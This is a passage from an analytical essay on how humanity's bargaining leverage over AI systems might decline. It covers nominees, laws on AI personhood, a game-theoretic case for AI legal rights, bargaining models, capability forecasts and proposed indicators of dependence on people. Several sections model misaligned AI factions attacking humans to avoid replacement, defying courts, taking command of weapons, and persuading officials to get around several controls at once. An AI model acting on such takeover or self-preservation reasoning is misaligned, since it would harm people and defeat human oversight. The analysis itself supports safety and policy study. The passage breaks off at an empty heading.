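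A faction would still face obstacles, since banks have to check who their customers are and a nominee could run off with the assets. The faction could hardly complain to a court that regards the assets as the nominee's. That gives each nominee some leverage, but a faction could limit it by using twenty nominees who hold 5 percent each. Millions of people could do the job, so the fee would fall towards the least that any of them would accept for the trouble and legal risk, as it does for Mohseni's interchangeable suppliers. Nominees and shell companies therefore already weaken the human monopoly on contracts and property considerably. They weaken the monopoly on public office much less, because voters or governments choose who serves and because the public's consent, which only humans can give, also matters.

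### Laws that deny AI personhood

By June 2026 at least nine American state legislatures had considered or passed laws denying that AI has consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

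Utah's law, in force since May 2024, forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI (AGORA, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, 2024). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which went to a House committee in September 2025 (LegiList, *HB 469*, 2025), would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. It would also deny them legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. The part about managers matters most here because it would make it harder for an AI to run a company openly, though a human manager could still do whatever an AI advised.

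The sponsors don't seem to be thinking about bargaining power. Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would" and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. The laws still protect the monopoly, but not very securely. A legislature can repeal its own statute, and a ban binds only one state. Companies formed in one American state can generally do business in the others, so a single state that welcomed AI-run companies could undercut bans elsewhere. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects politicians eventually to recognize some kind of personhood for AI, partly because judges and lawmakers could reason by analogy from corporate rights.

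### Companies that AIs run and people own

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, as a middle ground between a ban and full rights. It would hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. AIs would run it, but humans named in a public record would own it.

AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear, so a court that wants to punish one may not be able to tell which one acted. The A-corp is meant to solve this problem. Each of its legal acts would carry a digital certificate, and the AI manager holding the main key could give other AIs limited authority, such as permission to spend up to 100 dollars. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge to guard the company's money because they need it to pay for computing. Companies that let in AIs with conflicting goals would waste their money and fail. The survivors would behave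 like single agents with stable goals, and fines would influence them.

An A-corp would leave people with ownership, which is more than they would have if AIs could own everything themselves, but ownership may not give them much leverage. A faction would need only one owner for each company, and plenty of people would probably volunteer because owners would usually risk no more than their stake. Whichever AI held the main key could also spend the company's assets as it liked, and an owner who wanted them back would need a court that could make the AI give them up.

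### What a grant of rights would buy

Once AI systems can own things and sign for themselves, a faction no longer has to hire a human to do it. People can therefore offer AIs these rights in a bargain only once, because granting them gives up the leverage that came from AIs needing a human owner or signatory. People could repeal the rights later, but only if the AIs had not become powerful enough to prevent it.

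Salib and Goldstein think humans should grant AIs some legal rights, because this would make conflict less attractive to both sides. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, but no right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private.

Their argument concerns AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan strategically and are moderately powerful, so that neither side could be sure of winning a fight. Under current law, they argue, each side does best by attacking. A company that owns a misaligned AI wants to replace it, and the AI, knowing this, wants to stop the company for good. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs:

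| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. It does better by attacking either way, and so do humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

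A treaty in which both sides promised not to attack would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish that side. Courts can enforce small contracts, though. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each side gains 3 from a completed trade, such as swapping computing time for a vaccine, and that enforcement makes cheating unprofitable. Because trade can go on indefinitely while a war happens only once, each side has more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades, which is more than it could have won by attacking.

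Trade does not guarantee peace even in this model. If either side expects an attack, it still does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and it is one reason they favor granting rights early, when humans have to give something up to do so and thereby show that they mean to cooperate. They cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involved a group that expected to soon have no use for the other, which is the main worry with AI.

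The model's result also depends on how long the two sides expect trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the sides are patient. If there is some fixed chance after each trade that trading will stop, each side's expected total gain is limited. With gains of 3 per trade, that limit is above 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06 percent. At one trade a day, a side that expected to win would do better to attack at once if it saw more than about a 20 percent chance each year of trade ending. The payoffs are invented, so the 20 percent figure means little in itself, but a real AI faction could easily be too impatient or too pessimistic for the argument to work.

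A foreseeable end to trade causes a worse problem. If both sides knew when human work would stop being worth buying, the AI would gain by attacking shortly before that date, when it had few trades left to lose. Humans would expect this and want to attack first, the AI would then want to attack earlier still, and cooperation could unravel. Salib and Goldstein note that their result requires a game without a fixed last round.

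### If people have nothing left to sell

The argument for rights therefore depends on people having something to sell for a long time. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, as Noah Smith does, and accept the same exception for an AI that is short of the energy people need to live. They also say that AIs able to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them, in which case granting those AIs rights would make no difference.

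Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could make things worse in one case. A moderately powerful AI might use its earnings to become powerful enough to safely ignore humans. The rights would then have delayed a war that people might have won until they could no longer win it. To guard against this, Salib and Goldstein would legally bar AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. Penalties would reflect how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if it had harmed nobody yet.

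Below that limit, they argue, more capable AIs may gain even more from trading with people, because each hour of computing they spend on lesser work could have produced more elsewhere. But in Mohseni's model, greater capability also raises what an AI can make alone, so it depends less on people and has less reason to trade. If that dependence fell to a hundredth, and the gain in Salib and Goldstein's example fell with it from 3 per trade to 0.03, the AI would need about 167,000 trades to match a victory.

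Salib and Goldstein also compare trade only with war, so trade could keep the peace as they argue and still leave people worse off than before AI. The case for AI rights is strongest while AIs are dangerous but still need people, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

Legal rights for AIs would give people a new kind of leverage over them. A court can take little from an AI that owns nothing and expects its owner to delete it, but an AI with money, contracts and property can lose them. In Mohseni's terms, people would give up some of the AI's dependence on them and gain a cost they could impose on it, but only while courts can enforce their judgments.

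### When courts can no longer compel

A title to a data center is valuable because police, banks and neighbors respect it. A faction that could hold the building against the police would not need to buy the title or pay a person to hold it on the faction's behalf. It could also stop paying human landlords and shareholders. People would simultaneously lose the income their legal standing could earn from the faction and the protection that standing gave their own property.

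Factions could stop obeying the courts suddenly even if the courts' power declined gradually. Suppose a faction could gain 30 units by breaking a contract, and a court could order it to pay 100. It keeps the contract as long as it thinks the chance of having to pay is above 30 percent. A fall in that chance from 100 percent to 31 would change nothing visible, but at 29 percent the faction would break this contract and every other one on similar terms. Salib and Goldstein argue that law works partly by giving millions of people the same expectations about what others will do. One large unpunished breach could therefore lead suppliers, banks and rival factions to expect less enforcement, and some of them would stop obeying the courts too.

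The loss may be partial. If the faction stood to gain only 5 units by breaking a contract, a 6 percent chance of paying 100 would still deter it, so it would keep honoring small contracts after it began breaking large ones. A court that could not send police into a guarded site might still freeze a bank account. A faction too strong for the courts to restrain could still use them against weaker parties, who would get no such help against it.

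Rivalry between factions might keep courts working for longer. Mohseni cites the economist Robin Hanson's hope that humans could live on income from what they own if all parties accepted the same law. Several factions that used the same courts to deal with each other would have a reason to punish one that defied a judgment. But the courts would then depend on the factions for enforcement, and human owners would be safe only while it suited the factions to enforce human property rights along with their own.

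## Which contributions lose value first, and how fast

Thinking work will probably lose its bargaining value first, because software is easy to copy. Physical work and access will probably keep theirs longest. Weapons and legal standing have no fixed place in the order, since people could lose either in a day or keep it for decades.

The half-life of leverage is the time a contribution takes to lose half its bargaining value. Suppose a faction would lose 40 percent of its output if people withheld repairs. If that figure falls to 20 percent after three years and 10 percent after six, the half-life of repair work is three years. A contribution can also keep its full value until a substitute works. If the figure stayed at 40 percent for six years and then dropped to 5, the half-life would be six years, but there would be no visible decline in the fifth year.

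The table gives rough half-lives, counted from the end of 2026. The short ones assume fast progress in AI and robots, and the long ones assume slow progress. All assume that people act together, since people who undercut one another have little leverage from the start.

| Contribution | What replaces it | Fades or drops | Half-life and reason | Can people recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking work | AI that does whole jobs | Fades task by task, then drops with the last essential task (judgment) | 1 to 15 years, from forecasts of when AI will outdo experts (forecast) | Slowly, because training experts takes years (judgment) |
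| Physical work and access | Robots, or a few recruited people | Fades, then drops when machines can do the last essential repairs (judgment) | 5 to 50 years, from the growth in robot numbers and Lee's median for self-sufficient AI (forecast) | Yes, while enough people still know the work (judgment) |
| Chips and power | Other suppliers, efficient software, the faction's own plants | Fades (judgment) | 8 months if the faction only wants to do today's work, from past gains in training efficiency (measured up to 2023); 5 to 30 years if it must match rivals, because it needs its own chip plants (judgment) | Partly, with each better generation of chips (judgment) |
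| Weapons | Defences, spare sites, or AI command | Fades as AI output grows, drops if AI takes command (judgment) | 1 to 23 years, the time AI output takes to double in a fully automated economy or at 3 percent growth a year (forecast) | More weapons can restore a faded threat; lost command is probably gone for good (judgment) |
| Legal standing | Nominees, legal rights for AIs, or force that courts cannot match | Fees fade, then all value drops if courts lose power (judgment) | Under 5 years for contracts and property, because nominees are easy to find; for public office, as long as courts can compel (judgment) | Legislatures can repeal AI rights only while courts can enforce the repeal (judgment) |

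The figures for weapons assume that the damage people can do stays fixed. The one-year figure also applies only after robots have automated the economy, so that year can't begin until physical work has lost most of its value.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The case that thinking work loses value very quickly rests largely on research at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up the company's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's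 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather use AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their simple extrapolations of recent trends give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

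AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an easier milestone, reached when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave the automated coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected the harder milestone in 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's report. Since one report changed their forecasts this much, another could reverse the change.

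The writer Ramez Naam thinks such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew from June to October 2026, but far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations from METR's tests predicted. Naam's measure is more relevant to leverage, because a faction that dismissed its engineers would still need the untidy work done.

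AI researchers outside the leading companies expect a much longer transition. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest AI Impacts survey, in which 1,580 researchers, asked in December 2024, put a 50 percent chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date had been 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. For the automation of every occupation, the researchers gave 2098. The surveyors could not fully explain the 56-year gap, but the answer depends heavily on whether researchers think about tasks or whole jobs. Only 10 percent of the people invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The 15-year figure in the table comes from the 2042 date, which also covers physical tasks, so thinking work should lose its value somewhat earlier.

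Past forecasts give some reason to prefer the shorter half of the range. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He adds that when progress is accelerating, small changes in the rate can move the dates a lot.

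The half-life of thinking work is about one year on the fast view and 15 on the slow view, while that of physical work is about five years and 50. Physical work lasts longer on both views, by four years on the fast one and 35 on the slow one, and during that time factions would need people's physical work much more than their advice. But thinking work on the slow view outlasts physical work on the fast view, so the order is reliable only if roughly the same view holds for both.

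### How one loss speeds up another

Automating thinking work helps AI replace other human contributions, because AI that can do research can help design robots, chips and weapons. In their August forecasts, Lifland and Halstead both shortened the later stages of AI progress because AI might automate hardware research and production. Halstead did this by capping the time between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts at almost all thinking work. Each simulation had an equal chance of a two-year cap, a five-year cap, a ten-year cap or no cap. He also made this stage last at least six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case some steps must happen in sequence and can't be sped up.

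Faster research saves less time when people still have to build the product. Suppose a new robot takes two years to design and three to test and put into mass production. If AI does the design ten times as fast, the total falls from 5 years to 3.2. To shorten it much further, a faction would have to speed up its factories, which still need people.

AI research in turn depends on chips. In August the AI Futures Project changed its model so that a software improvement takes effect only after developers train a system that uses it, which made very fast progress less likely in the model. Whoever controls the chips can therefore slow the replacement of human thinking work and delay the better robots that would end the need for human manual labor.

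Losing work also weakens people's political position. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on influencing laws and public opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI profits instead of wages would also have less reason to represent its citizens. This would make it easier for AI companies to win legal rights for their systems. These political effects work through budgets and elections, so they are probably slower than AI's effect on research.

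The last contribution that machines can't make becomes more valuable as they take over the others, as checking did in the two-task example. If better software lets a data center produce ten times as much, a united repair crew could ask for ten times the pay. But the faction also gains ten times as much from a robot that can do the repairs, so as the price of human work rises, machines may replace it sooner.

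A single cheap substitute could also end several contributions at once. One official might be able to license a faction's power plant, let the faction hold property, and order the police to leave its sites alone. By persuading that official, the faction could weaken human control of electricity, legal standing and access together. Suppose the faction had an independent 50 percent chance each year of getting around each of these three controls. The chance of getting around all three in the same year would be 12.5 percent. If one official controlled all three and the faction had a 30 percent chance of persuading that official, the risk would more than double. These numbers are invented, and the persuasion experiments of 2026 did not test officials, but the example shows why adding up the separate half-lives can make people look safer than they are.

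### Three cases

**Rapid software progress, slow robots.** If the AI Futures Project is right about software and Lee is right about robots, thinking work loses most of its value by about 2028, while chip engineers, electricians and repair crews remain essential for decades. The faction can do today's work with fewer and fewer chips, but it still needs new ones to keep up with rivals.

In this scenario, people's legal standing would keep its value longer than their thinking work. A faction that employed thousands of people would need payrolls, leases and police protection. Nominees could lend it their names, but they couldn't provide a working court system. Weapons would probably keep their value too. If most of the growth came from getting more out of the same chips, people could still disable about the same share of the faction's output. People would be most exposed where software alone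 can do damage, for example if an AI broke into military networks or persuaded the people who run them.

If AI progress is slow everywhere, thinking work loses its value over 15 years or more, and physical work much later. Legal standing in contracts and property might lose its value first, because a faction can already use nominees and shell companies without better AI.

Weapons could keep their bargaining value longer than most labor. At 3 percent growth a year, an AI's output takes about 23 years to double, while the US estimate for China's nuclear arsenal implies a doubling in about seven. Governments could therefore keep the threat their weapons pose from shrinking if they chose to. But slow progress also gives them more occasions to hand machines a little more command, or to grant AIs another legal right, without an emergency to make anyone ask what the concession was worth.

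**Early automation of armed forces.** Suppose governments replace most soldiers with autonomous weapons while AI still can't do most jobs. If a faction then gains control of the weapons, people first lose the leverage they had as soldiers. Their legal standing soon loses its value too, because the courts can't compel a faction that is stronger than the police. Their labor keeps its value longer than either.

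Being needed would not protect workers very well if an AI could coerce them. In Mohseni's model, humans' disagreement payoff, which is what they get if talks fail, is their pre-AI payoff of 0.63 minus the share of it they would lose in a conflict. If automated weapons raised that share from 20 to 80 percent, the disagreement payoff would fall from about 0.51 to 0.13. The AI would depend on human work as much as before but could get that work for far less. Skilled workers would keep more bargaining power than others, because an AI could use threats to bring an engineer to the chip plant but could not easily tell whether the engineer was working badly on purpose.

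Governments would control the weapons at first, so the people who lost bargaining power early would be citizens whose rulers no longer needed willing soldiers. A faction would gain from this only by taking over the weapons or making a deal with the rulers.

### Losing the bargain before the AI is independent

People can fall below their pre-AI baseline while the AI still needs most of what they supply. Mohseni calculates an illustrative path from t = 0, where the AI could produce a tenth of its output alone, to t = 1, where it needs nobody. Along it, the AI's capability grows a thousandfold, its bargaining weight p rises from 0.15 to 1, and what humans would lose in a conflict rises from 20 to 95 percent of their pre-AI payoff. The calculation assumes that resources are three times as productive in human hands as before AI, so people need a third of them to reach their baseline. It also assumes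 that the AI does not care about people and that they can impose no costs on it.

At t = 0.27, exchange stops keeping people at their baseline. The AI would still lose about two thirds of its output without them, so it could give them up to two thirds of the resources, twice what they need, and still gain. But its bargaining weight has reached about 0.59, so it keeps most of the gains from cooperation. A good deal remains possible until t = 0.63, when the AI becomes too independent. The path has no calendar dates, but if it took ten years, people would fall below their baseline in the third year and a good deal would become impossible in the seventh.

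The early date depends heavily on Mohseni's assumption that the AI's bargaining weight rises fastest at the start. In the model, the failure would come at about t = 0.37 instead if the weight rose steadily from 0.15 to 1, and at about t = 0.56 if it stayed at 0.15. Nobody has measured how an AI's bargaining weight would change, so the model can't be used to predict how early the failure would come. It does show that the half-life of dependence overstates how long people are safe if the AI can also wait longer, move faster or commit itself more firmly.

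Late on the path, the human payoff stops falling for a while because the AI pays people just enough to keep them working. This payment is worth about 0.14 to them, compared with 0.63 before AI, and it ends when the AI no longer needs their work.

Competition among AIs can make the average human payoff fall below the baseline earlier. Mohseni reruns the path with five variants of AI that care about humans to different degrees, most of them a great deal. Variants that leave humans less keep more for their own goals and spread faster, although the most caring variants monitor and punish them. If the mix of variants stays fixed, the average human payoff falls below the baseline at t = 0.75. If selection changes the mix, this happens at t = 0.68 when selection is slow, 0.49 when it is medium and 0.29 when it is fast. A faction that treated its human partners generously could likewise lose ground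 to one that didn't, unless the partners gave it something worth at least as much as it gave up.

### Who keeps leverage longest

The half-lives in the table would differ greatly between groups of people. In Mohseni's example, the elite controls what the AI depends on and needs no care from the AI until independence passes 0.92. Everyone else already needs a level of care of 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. On the illustrative path, independence would reach 0.5 at t = 0.44 and 0.92 at t = 0.91, so the elite would keep its leverage for nearly half the path after most people needed a caring AI.

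Most of this gap comes from the numbers Mohseni assumes. The elite has a bargaining weight of 0.35 and loses 20 percent of its baseline in a conflict, while the rest have a weight of 0.15 and lose 80 percent. But a small group also has an advantage because satisfying it takes fewer resources. In the example, resources are ten times as productive as before AI, so the elite, 5 percent of the population, needs only half a percent of them to reach its baseline, plus 5 percent to supply the AI. A deal with the elite can benefit the AI until it depends on people for only about 5.5 percent of its output. For a deal that restores everybody's baseline, the limit is 15 percent.

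If the elite gains enough, the average can be above the baseline even though most people are below it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar illusion in a growing economy, where people may stay rich in absolute terms while losing influence over what the economy produces. They call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities. The owners of a chokepoint could escape both for a long time while everyone else went through relative and then absolute disempowerment.

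The group that controls the chokepoint can also change. Today it would include the few companies that make the best chips and the governments that regulate them. If software improved much faster than robots, it would also include repair crews and chip engineers, who are far more numerous. They could hold out only by acting together, and a faction would have a strong incentive to hire some of them away before they organized.

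## Measurements that would show the decline

The best-known measurements of AI track capability, but people can lose leverage without any change in capability. In Mohseni's model, the condition for a good deal depends on how much the AI depends on humans, 1 − θ, but not on its capability, which cancels out. Mohseni therefore advises monitoring how much of the labor, chips and power that AI systems need still requires humans.

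Suppose a powerful AI faction can produce 100 units with human help and would lose 70 percent of that without it. A weaker faction can produce only 10 units but would lose just 5 percent. If people need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before AI, they could get that share from the powerful faction, which would concede up to 70 percent, but not from the weaker one, which would concede at most 5 percent. A capability test would wrongly suggest that people could get a better trade deal from the weaker faction. Capability matters more for threats, which weaken as an AI's output grows.

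An AI could pass every test while firms still needed people. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that most tests use well-defined, easily checked tasks, while tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, and their goals can change along the way. Firms may also keep people because they don't trust the AI. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Workers kept for this reason have less bargaining power than they seem to, because a firm that pays someone to approve work the AI already does correctly would lose little if that person left.

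An AI faction could also be independent of people while failing many tests. If its machines could maintain its power supply and make its chips, it wouldn't have to make good advertisements or write good contracts to survive.

### How long AI would run without people

A direct measure of AI's dependence on people would be how long AI operations could continue if the people who support them stopped work. Analysts could estimate this separately for groups such as grid operators, data center technicians and chip engineers, using Cotra's proposed map of AI production to decide which groups to include.

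A single value of θ is not enough, because θ depends heavily on how long the stoppage lasts. Suppose a faction's data centers would run normally for ten days after the grid operators walked out, and then stop. Over a month they would produce a third of their normal output (θ = 0.33), and over a year less than 3 percent (θ = 0.03). If the operators had to give in after two weeks, the faction would lose only four days of output.

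Staffing records are the easiest place to start. They show the smallest crew a site runs with on nights and holidays, and how long it goes between jobs that need someone in the building. They can make a site look less dependent on people than it is, because a night crew can call for help and leave maintenance until Monday.

Outage logs show how much capacity a site loses before somebody arrives to fix a fault. Rare, large faults probably matter more than common small ones. Suppose a site has ten halls of 10,000 servers each. Thirty servers fail every day, and about once every 200 days each hall has a cooling or power fault that stops it until a person fixes it. If the staff left, the site would lose about 4 percent of its capacity to broken servers in 139 days, but cooling and power faults would have stopped about half the halls by then.

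Strikes come closest to a real withdrawal of labor, because people stop work on purpose. But managers and contractors cover for some of the strikers, unions often give notice, and the law may bar essential workers from striking. A strike therefore reduces output less than a complete withdrawal would.

Losses at one site can overstate the loss to the whole operation. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Within a week, computing for Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2 percent, but experiments on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Although this was a restriction on a model rather than a walkout, a faction could reroute work in the same way if technicians left one of its data centers.

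No company or government appears to publish withdrawal times. Operators have the records, but they also have good reasons to keep them private, since an attacker or a union could use them to find where a stoppage would hurt most. Regulators could instead require drills in which a site runs without staff for a set period while a crew waits outside. A withdrawal time longer than the faction needs to replace the people who left would be alarming. For example, if a site could run on its own for 18 months and repair robots could arrive in 12, a strike would not stop it.

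### Task time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the AI is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 or 80 percent. The 50 percent time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

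METR can measure a model's time horizon precisely only if its tests include tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee notes. Claude Mythos Preview later reached roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of the tests, where METR warns that its measurements are noisy.

In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work that takes judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models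 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The ability to design tests gives people bargaining power for two reasons. AI research still needs people to do it, and if people could no longer do it, they would have to trust AI to measure itself.

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do is a bigger advance at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a steady doubling time for task length can hide a change in how fast AI is improving.

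METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes people hard to replace. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences from real work: a computer can score every task, no task involves other AI agents, and few tasks penalise mistakes. Naam estimates that at 80 percent reliability, AI completes real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in AI's favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap exists because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might work up to ten times faster.

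For thinking work, the time horizon rises before humans lose leverage, probably too long before to show when the loss will come. A high score on open-ended work, such as designing tests, would be a more serious warning than another doubling of the time horizon on tasks that a computer can score.

METR has also tried a measure that is closer to dependence. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. In the first trial, six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very fast. People needed about 2,500 dollars of work for each 1 percent gain, and the models' horizons ranged from 0 to 3,300 dollars, so the best model was cheaper than people for gains up to about 1.3 percent.

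METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI's estimates. Newer models may also do better. Even an exact figure would not show how much a faction depends on its researchers, because if they left, it could pay more to have AI do the work. The researchers' leverage would then be worth the difference in cost, plus the value of any work the AI could not do at any price.

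### What AI companies report about their own research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The percentages don't measure how much of the work would have failed without the supervisors.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives limited evidence of how much the company still depends on its researchers. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research more by assisting people than by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. A company could therefore double its pace of progress, as METR thinks Anthropic roughly has, and still depend heavily on its researchers.

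OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring dependence on people because they record where people stepped in. In the half-year before its September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from November, estimates that between March and October the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight. The rate also varied by type of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them, and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

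A faction could beat these rates by trying again. If attempts were independent, three tries at a task with a 46 percent success rate would succeed at least once 84 percent of the time. But someone would have to recognise the successful attempt, and several attempts at one task often fail for the same reason.

OpenAI's figures are about itself, and it changed its method between the two reports. In September it used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may be the ones where human judgment matters most. The figures probably change at the same time as people lose leverage in AI research, and before they lose it in other fields, because AI companies adopt their own tools first. The lowest success rate for any kind of work matters more than the average, because one kind that fails without people can hold up everything else.

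Some of OpenAI's other numbers are poor measures of dependence on human workers. In mid-August its research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for each day of their own. In the design-and-checking example, that ratio could rise without limit and production would still stop without the checkers. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become bottlenecks.

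OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30 percent of their team's computing and 40 percent of its headcount. These answers measure how much people depend on AI. Asking how much computing a team would give up to keep its people for three months would measure how much the team depends on them, which is what gives them bargaining power. A steady fall in that amount would be a warning that they are losing it.

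### Labor's share of income

National statisticians measure labor's share of income, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 60 percent in the United States. Dependence on human labor is far higher than that today, so it could fall a long way before labor's share fell, and in Korinek and Suh's model wages can keep rising until machines do most tasks. The share therefore falls later than bargaining power does, perhaps by years.

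Labor's share of income can also fall without any loss of leverage, as it would if a mine kept only the one worker it couldn't run without. And it can stay high while leverage falls, because it includes the pay of musicians and others whose work an AI faction wouldn't need. A labor share for chipmaking, power, data centers and construction alone would be more useful, and statisticians already collect pay by industry.

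Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of output separately from the shares of labor and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much AI spends without supervision. Unsupervised spending would probably rise well before wages fell, because a firm can let an AI buy things long before it can do without its staff.

### Physical access, chips, weapons and legal standing

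The readings in the last column are judgments. The one-quarter figure in the chips row is the share of resources that people need in the two-faction example.

| Contribution | Indicator | Does anyone publish it? | Alarming reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Longest time a large data center or power station has run with nobody on site | Apparently not, though operators have entry logs | A year, breakdowns included |
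| Chips | Output an AI operation would lose in a year if its main chip supplier stopped selling to it | Apparently not, though sales figures are a starting point | Less than a quarter |
| Weapons | Whether commanders can get from a warning to an order with all AI systems switched off | Apparently not, and armed forces would probably keep it secret | A failed drill, or an end to drills |
| Legal standing | Share of large court orders that AI-run businesses obey | Apparently not, and few such businesses exist | One large order that nobody can enforce |

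The indicators for access and weapons can give advance warning of the loss of leverage if people hold regular drills, because a drill can reveal the problem before a conflict does. The chip indicator would also give advance warning, but estimating it means guessing how quickly a faction could find another supplier or make do with fewer chips.

Obedience to courts is a very late sign of the decline, because a faction may keep obeying until its chance of being made to pay is quite low. The time courts take to seize an AI-run company's assets in small cases would be a better early sign, since it can be measured before anyone has defied the courts in a large case.

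### Why the indicators could fail when people need them most

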